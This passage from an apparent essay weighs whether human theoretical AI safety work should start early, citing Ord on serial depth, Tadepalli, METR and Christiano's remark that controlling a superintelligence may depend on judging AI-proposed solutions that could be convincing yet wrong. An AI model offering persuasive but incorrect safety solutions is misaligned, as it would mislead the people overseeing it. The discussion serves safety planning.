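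Long projects suffer most, because they are the least likely to finish before such an AI exists. In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord gave reasons why some work is worth most when people do it early. One was "serial depth", meaning that some problems have steps that must be taken in order, so hiring more people at the last minute doesn't help. This is the traditional reason to begin theoretical work on AI risk decades ahead. An AI that thinks much faster than people could go through the steps quickly, which would greatly weaken that reason. It would do less to weaken another of his reasons, that early work can set the direction for everyone who comes later.

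Theorists may still have time if AI is slow to master their kind of work. In August 2026 Ord told Wiblin that much depends on whether progress in AI comes mostly from gradual improvement, which current models may manage, or from rare creative ideas, which they hadn't yet shown they could produce. METR's later report measured the speed of progress but didn't settle which of the two produced it. Tadepalli's distinction also matters, because an AI might automate research on training better models, where a benchmark score soon shows what works, while remaining much less reliable on a question such as whether a system's goals are safe.

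Christiano's description of the current plan gives human theorists some reason to hurry. He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving themselves. People would then have to judge whether the solution works, possibly within months, and without simply trusting the system that proposed it. A theorist who had already spent several years working out what a good solution looks like might save far more than the 18 days in the example, because the AI's speed doesn't help people who can't tell a correct solution from one that is only convincing. But this work helps only if it is done before the AI arrives, and an assistant professor who waits for tenure will start in 2032 at the earliest.
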